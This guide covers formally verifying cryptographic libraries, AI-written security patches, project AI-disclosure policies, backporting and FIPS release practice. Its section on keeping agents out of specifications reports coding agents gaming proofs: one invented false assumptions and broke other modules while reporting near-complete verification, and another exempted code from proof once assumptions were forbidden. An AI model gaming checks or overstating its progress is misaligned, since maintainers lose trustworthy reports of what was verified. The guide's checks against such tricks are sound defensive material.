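A specification can also expose a missing line of code, which mutation testing can't do. If Java's developers had tried to prove that their ECDSA rewrite met a specification that included the standard's range test, the proof would have failed.

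The specification has to be complete, though. If the specification for `verify_message` covered only valid signatures, a function that always returned 1 would meet it, so the specification must also require the function to return 0 for every invalid signature.

### A short specification for a long program

Microsoft's SymCrypt is the main cryptographic library in Windows. Its developers are moving parts of it from C to Rust. Ho and colleagues have proved some of this Rust code correct, along with experimental versions of other algorithms. The sizes, in lines, include:

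| Component | Specification | Rust code | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-3 and related hashes | 140 | 1,741 | 10,823 |
| ML-KEM | 308 | 2,349 | 25,389 |
| ML-DSA (experimental) | 500 | 3,352 | 35,006 |
| All nine components | 2,827 | 16,680 | 124,777 |

For ML-KEM, the specification is about an eighth as long as the code. It follows the published standard almost line by line, so a reviewer can compare the two side by side. Nobody has to read the proofs, but the reviewer also has to read the assumptions and the final theorems about the library's public functions, so there is more to read than the table suggests.

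The work exposed several bugs, including one in code for FrodoKEM, a more conservative alternative to ML-KEM. After decrypting a message, FrodoKEM encrypts the result again and compares the new ciphertext with the one it received. To keep the timing constant, the code combined all the differences into one 16-bit number, subtracted 1 and shifted the result right by 8 bits. The last eight bits were supposed to be all ones for a match and all zeros otherwise.

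That works for a combined difference of 0 or 1. But if the difference is 65,281, subtracting 1 gives 65,280, and the shift turns that into 255, which is eight ones in binary, so the function reported a match between two different inputs. The shift should have been 16 bits. A test that changed only the lowest bit of a message would have passed, but the code could not satisfy a specification that required 255 for equal inputs and 0 for all others.

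Good testing can find such bugs too. The proofs revealed that SymCrypt's SHA-3 code could produce wrong bytes when a program asked for output in several pieces. The SymCrypt team found the same bug independently by comparing implementations.

### Verified code in use

HACL* is a cryptographic library that researchers at Inria, Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University wrote mostly in F*, a language designed for proofs. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) gives its size as 245,000 lines of F*, from which tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Firefox and Linux use some of that code.

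Python adopted HACL* after a bug in its own SHA-3 code. msprotz (2022) proposed the change in *Replace built-in hashlib with verified implementations from HACL*. According to *Modularity, Code Specialization, and Zero-Cost Abstractions for Program Verification*, Python took six hash interfaces that accept a message in pieces, and they replaced code that had a history of vulnerabilities. The proofs cover memory safety, correct results and secret independence.

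In October 2025, the CPython project, which maintains the standard version of Python, updated its copy of HACL* to fix a memory leak. A memory-safe program never reads or writes memory it shouldn't, but it can still fail to free memory it no longer needs. Python's developers import such fixes with a script and don't edit the HACL* files by hand. If an agent patched Python's copy directly, Python would contain code that nobody had verified.

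Amazon proves some of its code at the level of machine code. Its s2n-bignum collection contains hand-written assembly for the arithmetic in AWS-LC, Amazon's cryptographic library. Amazon Web Services (2024) states that, for two widely used elliptic-curve algorithms, the exact bytes the processor runs are proven to give the same result as a mathematical specification. The proofs don't depend on a compiler, but they do assume that the specification is right, the proof checker works and Amazon's model of the processor matches real chips. Since late 2025, s2n-bignum has also included proofs that running time doesn't depend on secrets, based on the same kind of processor model.

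One addition to s2n-bignum was an encryption routine that handles five blocks at a time and has special logic for incomplete ones. According to *Formally verified AES-XTS*, the routine was too complex for manual review to guarantee its correctness. A proof was therefore a better basis for accepting this large change.

A third project, mlkem-native, combines C and assembly. Both AWS-LC and libOQS, a library of post-quantum algorithms, use it. Amazon Web Services (2026) counts 191 proofs for the C code and 36 for the assembly. According to the project, all its Arm and Intel assembly is proved correct, memory-safe and constant-time, but the C code is proved only to be free of memory errors and integer overflows. Kostic (2026), in *Deploying formally verified PQ crypto at scale*, adds that the C proofs also cover correct results "in some cases". Where they don't, a C function could return a wrong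 answer and still pass its proof, so the project also needs ordinary tests.

### Where a proof stops

Most of the published failures came from mistakes in the specification, in code outside the proof or in a proof that nobody had run, rather than from a checker accepting an invalid step.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved at the German company secunet. In the SSH code, the agent swapped two values when deriving the session keys. The code passed every proof, and the opening exchange seemed to work, but the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH. The proofs had established only that the program would not crash or misuse memory.

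A FrodoKEM encoder in the same collection always put two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest version of the algorithm. It also passed every proof, but published test vectors for the larger versions exposed the error.

The best-documented dispute concerns libcrux, a Rust library from Cryspen, the company Bhargavan co-founded. On 5 February 2026, Symbolic Software, Nadim Kobeissi's auditing firm, published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and related code. Bhargavan replied a week later that bugs in verified libraries usually turn up in the unverified parts. HACL* had needed only two corrections to its specifications in nine years, and its users more often found bugs in the unverified C code around it. He wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux.

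Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", replied the same day with three bugs. One was in the specification of ML-KEM decompression, which expands a shortened number to roughly its original value. To round a division to the nearest whole number, a program adds half the divisor before dividing. The specification always added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 rounded down. That is correct for compression, which divides by 3,329, but decompression divides by a power of two. For numbers shortened to one bit, the specification turned 0 into 832 instead of 0.

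Another specification left out a step of ML-KEM encryption. In both cases libcrux's running code was correct, so an attempt to complete the proof would have failed and revealed the mismatch. But the project's build accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. The third bug was a false statement that certain 12-bit values fit into a single bit. It was in a module whose proofs the build skipped by default because they were slow, although the documentation listed that module as fully verified.

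Bhargavan had written that every change must "reverify all the code" before merging. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, found no build configuration that turned on the slow proofs. Both could be right, since a build can run the proof tool on every change and still accept anything on its list of exceptions. The firm sells audits and its tone is hostile, but it quotes the settings and gives arithmetic that anyone can repeat.

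The June revision of *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. One of these was a wrong description of multiplication in ML-DSA that other proofs assumed was correct. Such an error is especially dangerous because a valid proof from a false assumption can reach a false conclusion. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified code, but the two projects differed significantly in how they documented and checked their proofs.

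Cryspen published fixes to the unverified wrappers on 12 February, and its notice in the GitHub Advisory Database (2026) credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the bugs. Bhargavan later told The Register, "we did not do great with these advisories," according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*.

Compilers, hardware and timing can also undermine a sound proof. Ho and colleagues assume that the Rust compiler and the tools that translate Rust into Lean are correct. They also rely on their own descriptions of 133 processor operations, 11 of which are plain assumptions. Their proofs don't cover timing, which needs the separate checks on compiled code. Developers can prove timing properties of assembly, as Amazon does. PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* describes another ML-KEM implementation with proofs of correctness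 and timing protection.

### What AI has done to the cost

Early in their project, Ho and colleagues took about six months to verify one layer of ML-KEM. Now an agent takes about a week to formalise, write and verify another whole algorithm, and people spend a few days reviewing it. Ho and colleagues estimate that proofs cost a few dollars per line of Rust. At three dollars a line, verifying SymCrypt's ML-KEM code would cost about $7,000. On seven hard proofs, Claude Opus 5 was 2.8 times as fast as Opus 4.8 and 2.5 times cheaper.

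Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, report an even lower figure. Their system, CryptoProver, runs a coding agent and checks its work. Using Claude Fable 5, it wrote all the intermediate specifications and proofs for curve25519-dalek, an elliptic-curve library that Signal uses, in 11.4 hours for $467. An earlier three-person team had taken five months to verify the library. The comparison overstates CryptoProver's advantage, because people had already prepared specifications of the public functions, a library of background facts and an order of work for it. For a portable version of the cipher ChaCha20, the proofs took 15 minutes and cost $4.14.

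Philipp estimates that agents cut the human time by a factor of 20 to 40. This estimate rests mainly on one comparison, in which a junior developer spent six weeks on a FrodoKEM implementation and the agent needed about six hours of supervision. Neither version had a proof that its results were correct.

These savings are for Rust and SPARK, a form of Ada designed for proofs. Much existing cryptographic code is in C, which makes reasoning about memory harder. Agents also need more help proving that an algorithm is secure than proving that code implements it correctly. *ShannonProver* (2026) found that agents can do a substantial part of the work on security proofs, but splitting up large proofs and writing the specification remain difficult.

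### Keeping the agent out of the specification

An agent that can edit both the code and its specification can make a failing proof pass by weakening the specification. In the remainder example, it could replace "returns the remainder of *x* divided by 3,329" with "returns a number below 3,329", which a function that always returns 0 would satisfy.

An early version of CryptoProver reported that it had finished verifying 97.1% of curve25519-dalek. Sun and colleagues audited the result and found that 11 of the proofs depended on assumptions the agent had invented, 10 of which were false. One amounted to claiming that any string of bytes was the compressed form of any point on the curve. Another five proofs had broken other modules. In fresh sessions, the model proved corrected versions of all 11 without invented assumptions, for $45.

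The agent's prompt forbade new assumptions and damage to other modules, but software enforced only the ban on changing the specification being proved. That ban held through all 451 rounds of work, while the agent broke the other two rules. Philipp had a similar experience. The agent in that case used assumptions to suppress failing proofs, and when a new instruction forbade this, it began to exempt pieces of code from proof instead.

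A maintainer can block most of these tricks with automatic checks, several of which come from CryptoProver:

| What the agent might do | What the project should check |
|---|---|
| Weaken the specification | It matches the approved copy exactly |
| Invent an assumption | Every assumption is on an approved list, with its wording unchanged |
| Leave a proof blank or exempt code from proof | No new placeholder or exemption exists without a person's approval |
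| Break another module | The whole library passes on a clean machine, including the slow proofs |
| Change the proof tool or its settings | Those files match the approved copies |

Sun and colleagues warn that their checks can't catch a trick nobody has anticipated. The checks also don't show that the approved specification is right. Ho and colleagues therefore run their specifications on official test vectors and prove general properties, such as that decryption reverses encryption. Even a simple test with an input of zero would have exposed libcrux's rounding error.

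Sometimes the specification does need to change, for example when the library adds an algorithm. The agent can draft the new text but should submit it as a separate patch. A person then compares it with the standard and approves it before the agent starts on the proofs. If the agent later finds that the specification is wrong, it should report a counterexample and stop.

### Choosing between a small patch and a large proof

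To choose between a small unproved patch and a large proved one, a maintainer can compare what a person would have to check in each. For the small patch, that means the diff and all the code it relies on or affects. For the large patch, it means the specification, the theorems about public functions, the assumptions and any code outside the proof. The large patch is the better choice if its list is easier to check completely, the agent had no way to change the specification, and the proof covers the property that matters, including what the code must refuse. Otherwise, the maintainer should choose the small patch.

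A new ML-KEM implementation can easily meet these conditions, because the standard is exact and its formal version is only a few hundred lines long. Certificate verification is a poor candidate for a large rewrite unless someone first writes a complete specification, which may be harder to review than the patch. Proving memory safety is not enough for a rewrite of signature code, since Java's version would have accepted zeros without any memory error.

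OpenSSL's CMS buffer flaw needed a small patch. Moving that code to a proved implementation would have taken longer, while users remained exposed, and required changes to five release series. A project can release the small fix first and work on a proved replacement later. Once the replacement is in place, even a one-line edit has to pass the full proof again before anyone merges it.

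## Accepting, recording and releasing the patch

After review and testing, a maintainer has to decide whether to accept the patch, what to record about its origin and how to get it to users safely. OpenSSL adopted rules on the first two in June 2026. Contributors may use any AI tools, but if a tool wrote a non-trivial part of a submission, they must declare it and have signed a new contributor agreement. The rules apply to OpenSSL's own developers as well as to outsiders.

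### OpenSSL's AI policy

OpenSSL considers AI help non-trivial when the tool "has generated meaningful code, logic, or documentation". Completing a single line, reformatting and spell-checking count as trivial. Contributors who are unsure must declare the help.

They do so at the end of the commit message, the note that Git stores with each change. For a corrected version of the imaginary `verify_message` fix, it could look like this:

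```
Reject messages too short to hold a signature

verify_message() read past the end of such messages. Return 0,
as for any other invalid signature, because some callers treat
every other value as success.

Assisted-by: Claude:claude-sonnet-4-6
```

The last line names the tool, then the model and its version if known. OpenSSL's vulnerability credits usually name only people and their employers, so these lines could show much more clearly how much of the library's code comes from AI.

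The new contributor agreement deals mainly with copyright. The old one assumed that contributors had written their code themselves and could license it. OpenSSL explains that most countries grant copyright only for human work, so code that a model wrote alone may have no owner. The new agreement lets contributors submit such code without claiming to own it. They also promise that they have disclosed the AI's help, followed the tool's terms, "reviewed and understood" its output and, as far as they know, copied nothing unlawfully. A company can sign for its staff's work, but each developer must also sign individually, according to OpenSSL's *Contributor Agreements*.

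The promise to review the output supports the policy's ban on submissions that no human has reviewed. A person must direct the work, read and test the result, and take responsibility for it. Maintainers can't tell from a diff whether the submitter understood it, but they can ask the submitter to explain it. Someone who can't explain why `verify_message` returns 0 instead of −1 probably hasn't reviewed the patch properly.

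The policy holds AI-written code to the same standards as any other code and requires appropriate tests. It doesn't specify negative tests or timing tests, so the maintainer has to decide which ones the patch needs.

### Why a trivial contribution can be dangerous

OpenSSL's exemption for trivial help concerns authorship and disclosure, so it doesn't show that a one-line change is safe. An AI tool completing a single line could easily have made the copy-and-paste error in OpenSSL 3.5.0, and the contributor might not have had to declare the tool's help.

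The contributor agreement has a separate exemption, based on copyright law. OpenSSL may accept spelling corrections, whitespace changes and "in some cases one-line bugfixes" without a signed agreement if the author and every approving reviewer consider the change trivial. Such a change can still affect security, since a single comparison may well be too short for copyright protection but could be all that prevents an attacker from recovering a private key.

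Rules about who wrote the code are especially hard to apply to deleted lines. An agent that removes a call from a random number generator writes no new code, so a contributor could honestly think there was nothing to declare. Debian's two deleted lines would also have looked trivial if judged by length.

The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* similarly exempt identifier completion, variable renaming and reformatting, but ask contributors to consider whether a reviewer would benefit from knowing about the tool anyway. Reviewers of a cryptographic library will often benefit. Botan's flaw came from calling `certificate_known`, a plausible function with a misleading name, and an AI tool could suggest such a name after a few keystrokes.

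A maintainer should therefore decide how much review a patch needs regardless of whether its author had to declare anything. Even a one-character change to a signature check needs a full review.

### What other projects require

Explicit rules on AI are far from universal among cryptographic projects. Trusted Firmware hosts Mbed TLS, a library often used in small devices. Its *AI Policy* (2025) permits AI-assisted contributions and deals mainly with licensing. The contribution guides for three other libraries don't mention AI: rustls' *Contributing* (as packaged with version 0.23.37), GnuTLS's *Information about our contribution rules and coding style* (as packaged with version 3.8.12) and Botan's *Notes for New Contributors*.

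NLnet Labs, which develops software for the internet's domain name system, takes the strictest position. Its *LLM POLICY* (2026) requires a human to write all code and documentation.

| Project | AI-written code | Disclosure of AI use | Who vouches for a contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | Allowed | Required, with the tool and model | A person who has signed the new agreement |
| Trusted Firmware | Allowed | Recommended, in the commit message | The contributor, under each project's own rules |
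| Linux kernel | Allowed, but a maintainer may refuse it outright | Expected, with details of the tools and testing | A person who adds a "Signed-off-by" line |
| GnuTLS | No stated rule | No stated rule | A person who adds a "Signed-off-by" line with their real name |
| Botan | No stated rule | No stated rule | The contributor, with a cryptographic signature on each commit if possible |
| rustls | No stated rule | No stated rule | No special certification |
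| NLnet Labs | Refused, except as a suggested fix in a bug or vulnerability report | Required in reports and other communication | A human author who has checked any AI findings |

NLnet Labs also lets contributors use AI for analysis and review. In practice, its rule is close to having an agent locate a fault and a person write the fix, which is reasonable for the most delicate cryptographic code. The drawback is that a person has to write every fix, even simple ones. A ban on AI-written code is also hard to enforce, because a careful contributor can make it look like their own.

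Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, rejects any ban on AI coding tools. He thinks that contributors must understand their code and that the tools they used don't matter. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) quotes him dismissing "stupid rules" against particular tools. He was answering another kernel developer, Laurent Pinchart, who had argued that the project still needs clear expectations about AI, even if some people ignore them.

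### Is it worth recording the model?

Early in 2026, the kernel project began asking contributors to name the AI tool and model in an Assisted-by line, a label like OpenSSL's. In July, Corbet (2026) circulated a proposal in *coding-assistants* to replace the name with "LLM", because naming models gave their makers free advertising and gave reviewers little information. Corbet noted that at least one maintainer was already removing the lines before accepting patches.

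In October, the kernel's senior maintainers agreed to abolish the label disclosing AI use. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that only 1,884 of 18,533 changes to version 7.3, about 10%, carried the label. One maintainer guessed that about 90% of contributors used AI models. Some contributors didn't know about the rule, and others chose not to disclose their AI use, partly because they feared a backlash. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer contains the rule.

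Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch, but suggested putting that information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Git doesn't normally store that email with the code. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, argues that this will make it hard to tell whether a serious defect came from AI-written code.

This is a good reason for a cryptographic library to keep the label. If maintainers discover that one model often leaves out a range check, and commit messages name the model, the maintainers can find its other patches and review them again. But they can't assume that unlabelled patches are human work, especially if most contributors ignore the disclosure rule. OpenSSL may get better compliance because its contributors sign an agreement to disclose AI use, but it hasn't published compliance figures.

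Knowing what the model did is also useful. In the discussion of Corbet's proposal, Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested adding a short list such as "[design, codegen, tests]". That would warn a reviewer when the same model wrote both the code and its tests. OpenSSL's format has no place for such a list, but a contributor can put it in the body of the commit message.

Projects have not agreed on how much AI use requires disclosure. On the Linux kernel mailing list, one developer asked whether the disclosure label should cover both an unreviewed patch from a single prompt and one that a person had carefully checked. A project can avoid some of the confusion by asking contributors what the tool changed instead of how much it helped.

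### From approval to release

A named person has to take responsibility for the patch. In the Linux kernel, a Signed-off-by line certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code, and AI agents are not allowed to add one. The line doesn't certify that the code is correct. A cryptographic project should therefore also record who reviewed the patch, and at least one reviewer should be someone other than the submitter. The agent needs neither permission to merge changes nor access to the keys used to sign releases.

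The kernel's rules also sensibly require an AI assistant to reproduce any non-trivial bug, test its fix, state what it couldn't test and leave the person to send the result. But the studies of AI-written security patches give maintainers little reason to rely on the rules' claim that an AI assistant that can find a bug can also fix it in all but a few very rare cases.

GnuTLS intends its reviews to be lightweight and leaves compilation and testing to automated systems. Its review checklist covers tests, documentation, consistency and "obvious mistakes", but has no item on security. That may be enough for a documentation change, but most of the historical flaws were not obvious from the changed lines. GnuTLS does require new functions to have tests for failure as well as success, which is a useful rule for any cryptographic library.

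#### Separate the fix from the clean-up

The maintainer should put the fix and any clean-up into separate commits. The Rustls project prefers small commits that do one thing and asks contributors to separate refactoring from changes in behaviour. The Botan project suggests using a single commit for most diffs under about 100 lines and splitting them only when that helps reviewers.

For a security fix, the rustls rule is safer. Suppose an agent renames a variable in 20 places and adds one length check. If both changes are in one commit, a maintainer who wants the check in an older version also has to copy the renaming or separate it out. Undoing the commit to restore the old name would remove the check too. The test can stay in the same commit as the fix because it should normally be added to every version that gets the fix.

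#### Check the patch again in older versions

Backporting means copying a fix to an older version. Git can often do this automatically if the nearby text is the same, but it doesn't check whether the code still behaves the same way there.

Suppose the newest version of `verify_message` returns 0 for success and a negative number for failure, as most GnuTLS functions do, while an older version still returns 1 for a valid signature and 0 for an invalid one. Adding `return -1` for short messages is correct in the newest version. Git could copy the new lines into the older version without reporting a conflict, but callers there would treat −1 as success and accept the message.

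A backport can go wrong even between releases with the same first number, such as OpenSSL 3.4 and 3.6. OpenSSL's *Release Strategy* (2014) guarantees that such releases have compatible interfaces for other programs, but functions inside the library can still differ. In release 1.0.2i, OpenSSL's developers left out a safety check while backporting code, which made programs crash.

Each backport needs its own review and tests. The maintainer should run the new test on the old version before adding the fix. If the test passes, the flaw may be absent, or the test may not reach it in that version. Someone then has to reread the function and its callers to find out which. An agent can prepare the backports, but its success on the main version is weak evidence that the backports are correct.

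#### Prepare a way back

Before the release, the maintainer should prepare and test a patch that removes the fix from each version. If the maintainer waits until something breaks, later changes may depend on the fix and make it harder to remove.

The maintainer should also write down what reverting the patch would expose. Returning to a Low-severity flaw may be acceptable if the fix has created a Critical one, as OpenSSL's hurried memory fix did in 2016. If the original flaw lets attackers forge signatures, disabling the affected feature would usually be better than restoring the old code.

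GnuTLS's rule for changes that could break existing programs is to add a setting and leave the new behaviour off by default, so users can reverse the change without installing another release. That works for a new feature but is usually wrong for a security fix, since leaving the fix off would keep most users vulnerable.

Removing a faulty patch doesn't strengthen any weak keys that people have already made with it. Changes to random number generation and key creation therefore need more testing before release, even if the old code is easy to restore.

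### Changes inside a FIPS module

Many US government systems are only allowed to use officially validated cryptographic modules to protect sensitive data. The Cryptographic Module Validation Program, run by the US standards agency NIST and Canada's cybersecurity centre, validates a specific version of a module on specific platforms. If a developer changes even one line inside the module, the existing certificate doesn't cover the new version.

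An accredited laboratory has to assess the change and submit it to the programme. The programme's rules distinguish between several kinds of change:

| Change to the module | What the programme requires |
|---|---|
| No effect on security-relevant features | The laboratory confirms this and submits the evidence |
| A fix for a published CVE | The laboratory tests the affected requirements, through a route intended to be faster than an ordinary update |
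| Other changes affecting less than 30% of security-relevant features | The laboratory tests the changes and repeats a set of regression tests |
| Larger changes | A full validation |

The 30% limit refers to security features, not lines of code. A short patch to a shared random number generator may therefore need more work than a long patch to a single error message. The laboratory makes an initial judgement, and the validation programme makes the final decision.

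OpenSSL builds its FIPS module as a separate file, and users can combine an older validated module with a newer version of the rest of the library. A fix to certificate parsing, which is outside the module, can therefore reach them without revalidation. But some of the flaws repaired in 2026 were inside the module, including the AES flaw and the missing comparison that could expose a private key. Until the fixed module is validated, organisations that need FIPS validation may have to choose between keeping a module with a known flaw and using an unvalidated one.

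Maintainers can't make that choice for every user, but they can release the repair promptly and say whether the module is affected. OpenSSL keeps a list of the source files in its module, so an automatic check can warn a reviewer when an agent changes one of them. The agent's instructions should state whether it may change those files.

If the root cause of a flaw is inside the module, the maintainer should repair the module. Asking the agent to block dangerous inputs outside the module would avoid revalidation, and may be useful as a temporary measure if every route to the flaw passes through the new check. However, any caller that bypasses the check remains vulnerable until the module is repaired.

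### Speed and care

Attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw is, and AI is making that information easier to use. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn public information about a vulnerability into a working exploit. Keeping a flaw secret until release day therefore protects users less than it used to, and projects need to patch and release faster.

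Producing more patches doesn't fix the shortage of people who can check them. Morelli, in *Anthropic's Glasswing logged 10,000 vulnerabilities in a month*, reports that Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 High or Critical vulnerabilities. Only about 2,100 of these had a released fix by 22 May 2026. Anthropic described verification and patching as the limiting step.

Outsiders have questioned these results. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched, and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Five months into the project, VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, found 202 fixed findings from 113 projects in a ledger of Glasswing results. The ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones, so VulnCheck doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of findings were real.

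A duplicate can still be a real flaw, so the ledger alone doesn't disprove that figure. VulnCheck also cites the experience of curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. Anthropic's Mythos model reported five findings in curl, of which three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. Five findings are too few to establish an error rate, but someone had to investigate all five to identify the vulnerability.

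Maintainers can save time by removing delays between checks. Two people can review a patch at once while automated systems test it, and others can prepare the backports. The table below gives a reasonable division for an emergency, although no experiment has tested it:

| Step | What to do in an emergency |
|---|---|
| Wait for the next scheduled release | Skip the wait |
| Discuss style or tidy nearby code | Postpone |
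| Measure performance or run a fuzzer for several days | Start before release and continue afterwards |
| Revalidate the FIPS module | Start promptly, but don't delay the public fix |
| Read the whole patch and the code it affects | Keep, with a second reviewer working at the same time if possible |
| Test the reported flaw and the inputs the library must refuse | Keep |
| Run the main test suite on every supported platform | Keep, in parallel with review |
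| Test secret-handling code for timing leaks | Keep if the patch changes that code |
| Check every backport separately | Keep |
| Prepare a reversal | Keep |

The severity of the flaw should determine whether to treat it as an emergency. If attackers are already forging certificates, waiting a week for a perfect patch may do more harm than releasing a narrow fix with minor problems.

Maintainers should normally release the fix for all affected versions together. Otherwise the first update can reveal the flaw in versions that are still unpatched, as Apple's iPhone update did for Macs in 2014. If one backport isn't ready, it is usually better to hold the others for a few hours. If attacks have already begun, maintainers may have to release the finished versions and tell users of the rest how to disable the vulnerable feature.

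A temporary workaround, such as disabling an algorithm, can buy time for review, but it needs testing too. Programs might switch to a weaker algorithm or fail to connect. The advisory should explain how to restore the feature once the repair is installed, since a forgotten workaround can leave users with the weaker algorithm for years.
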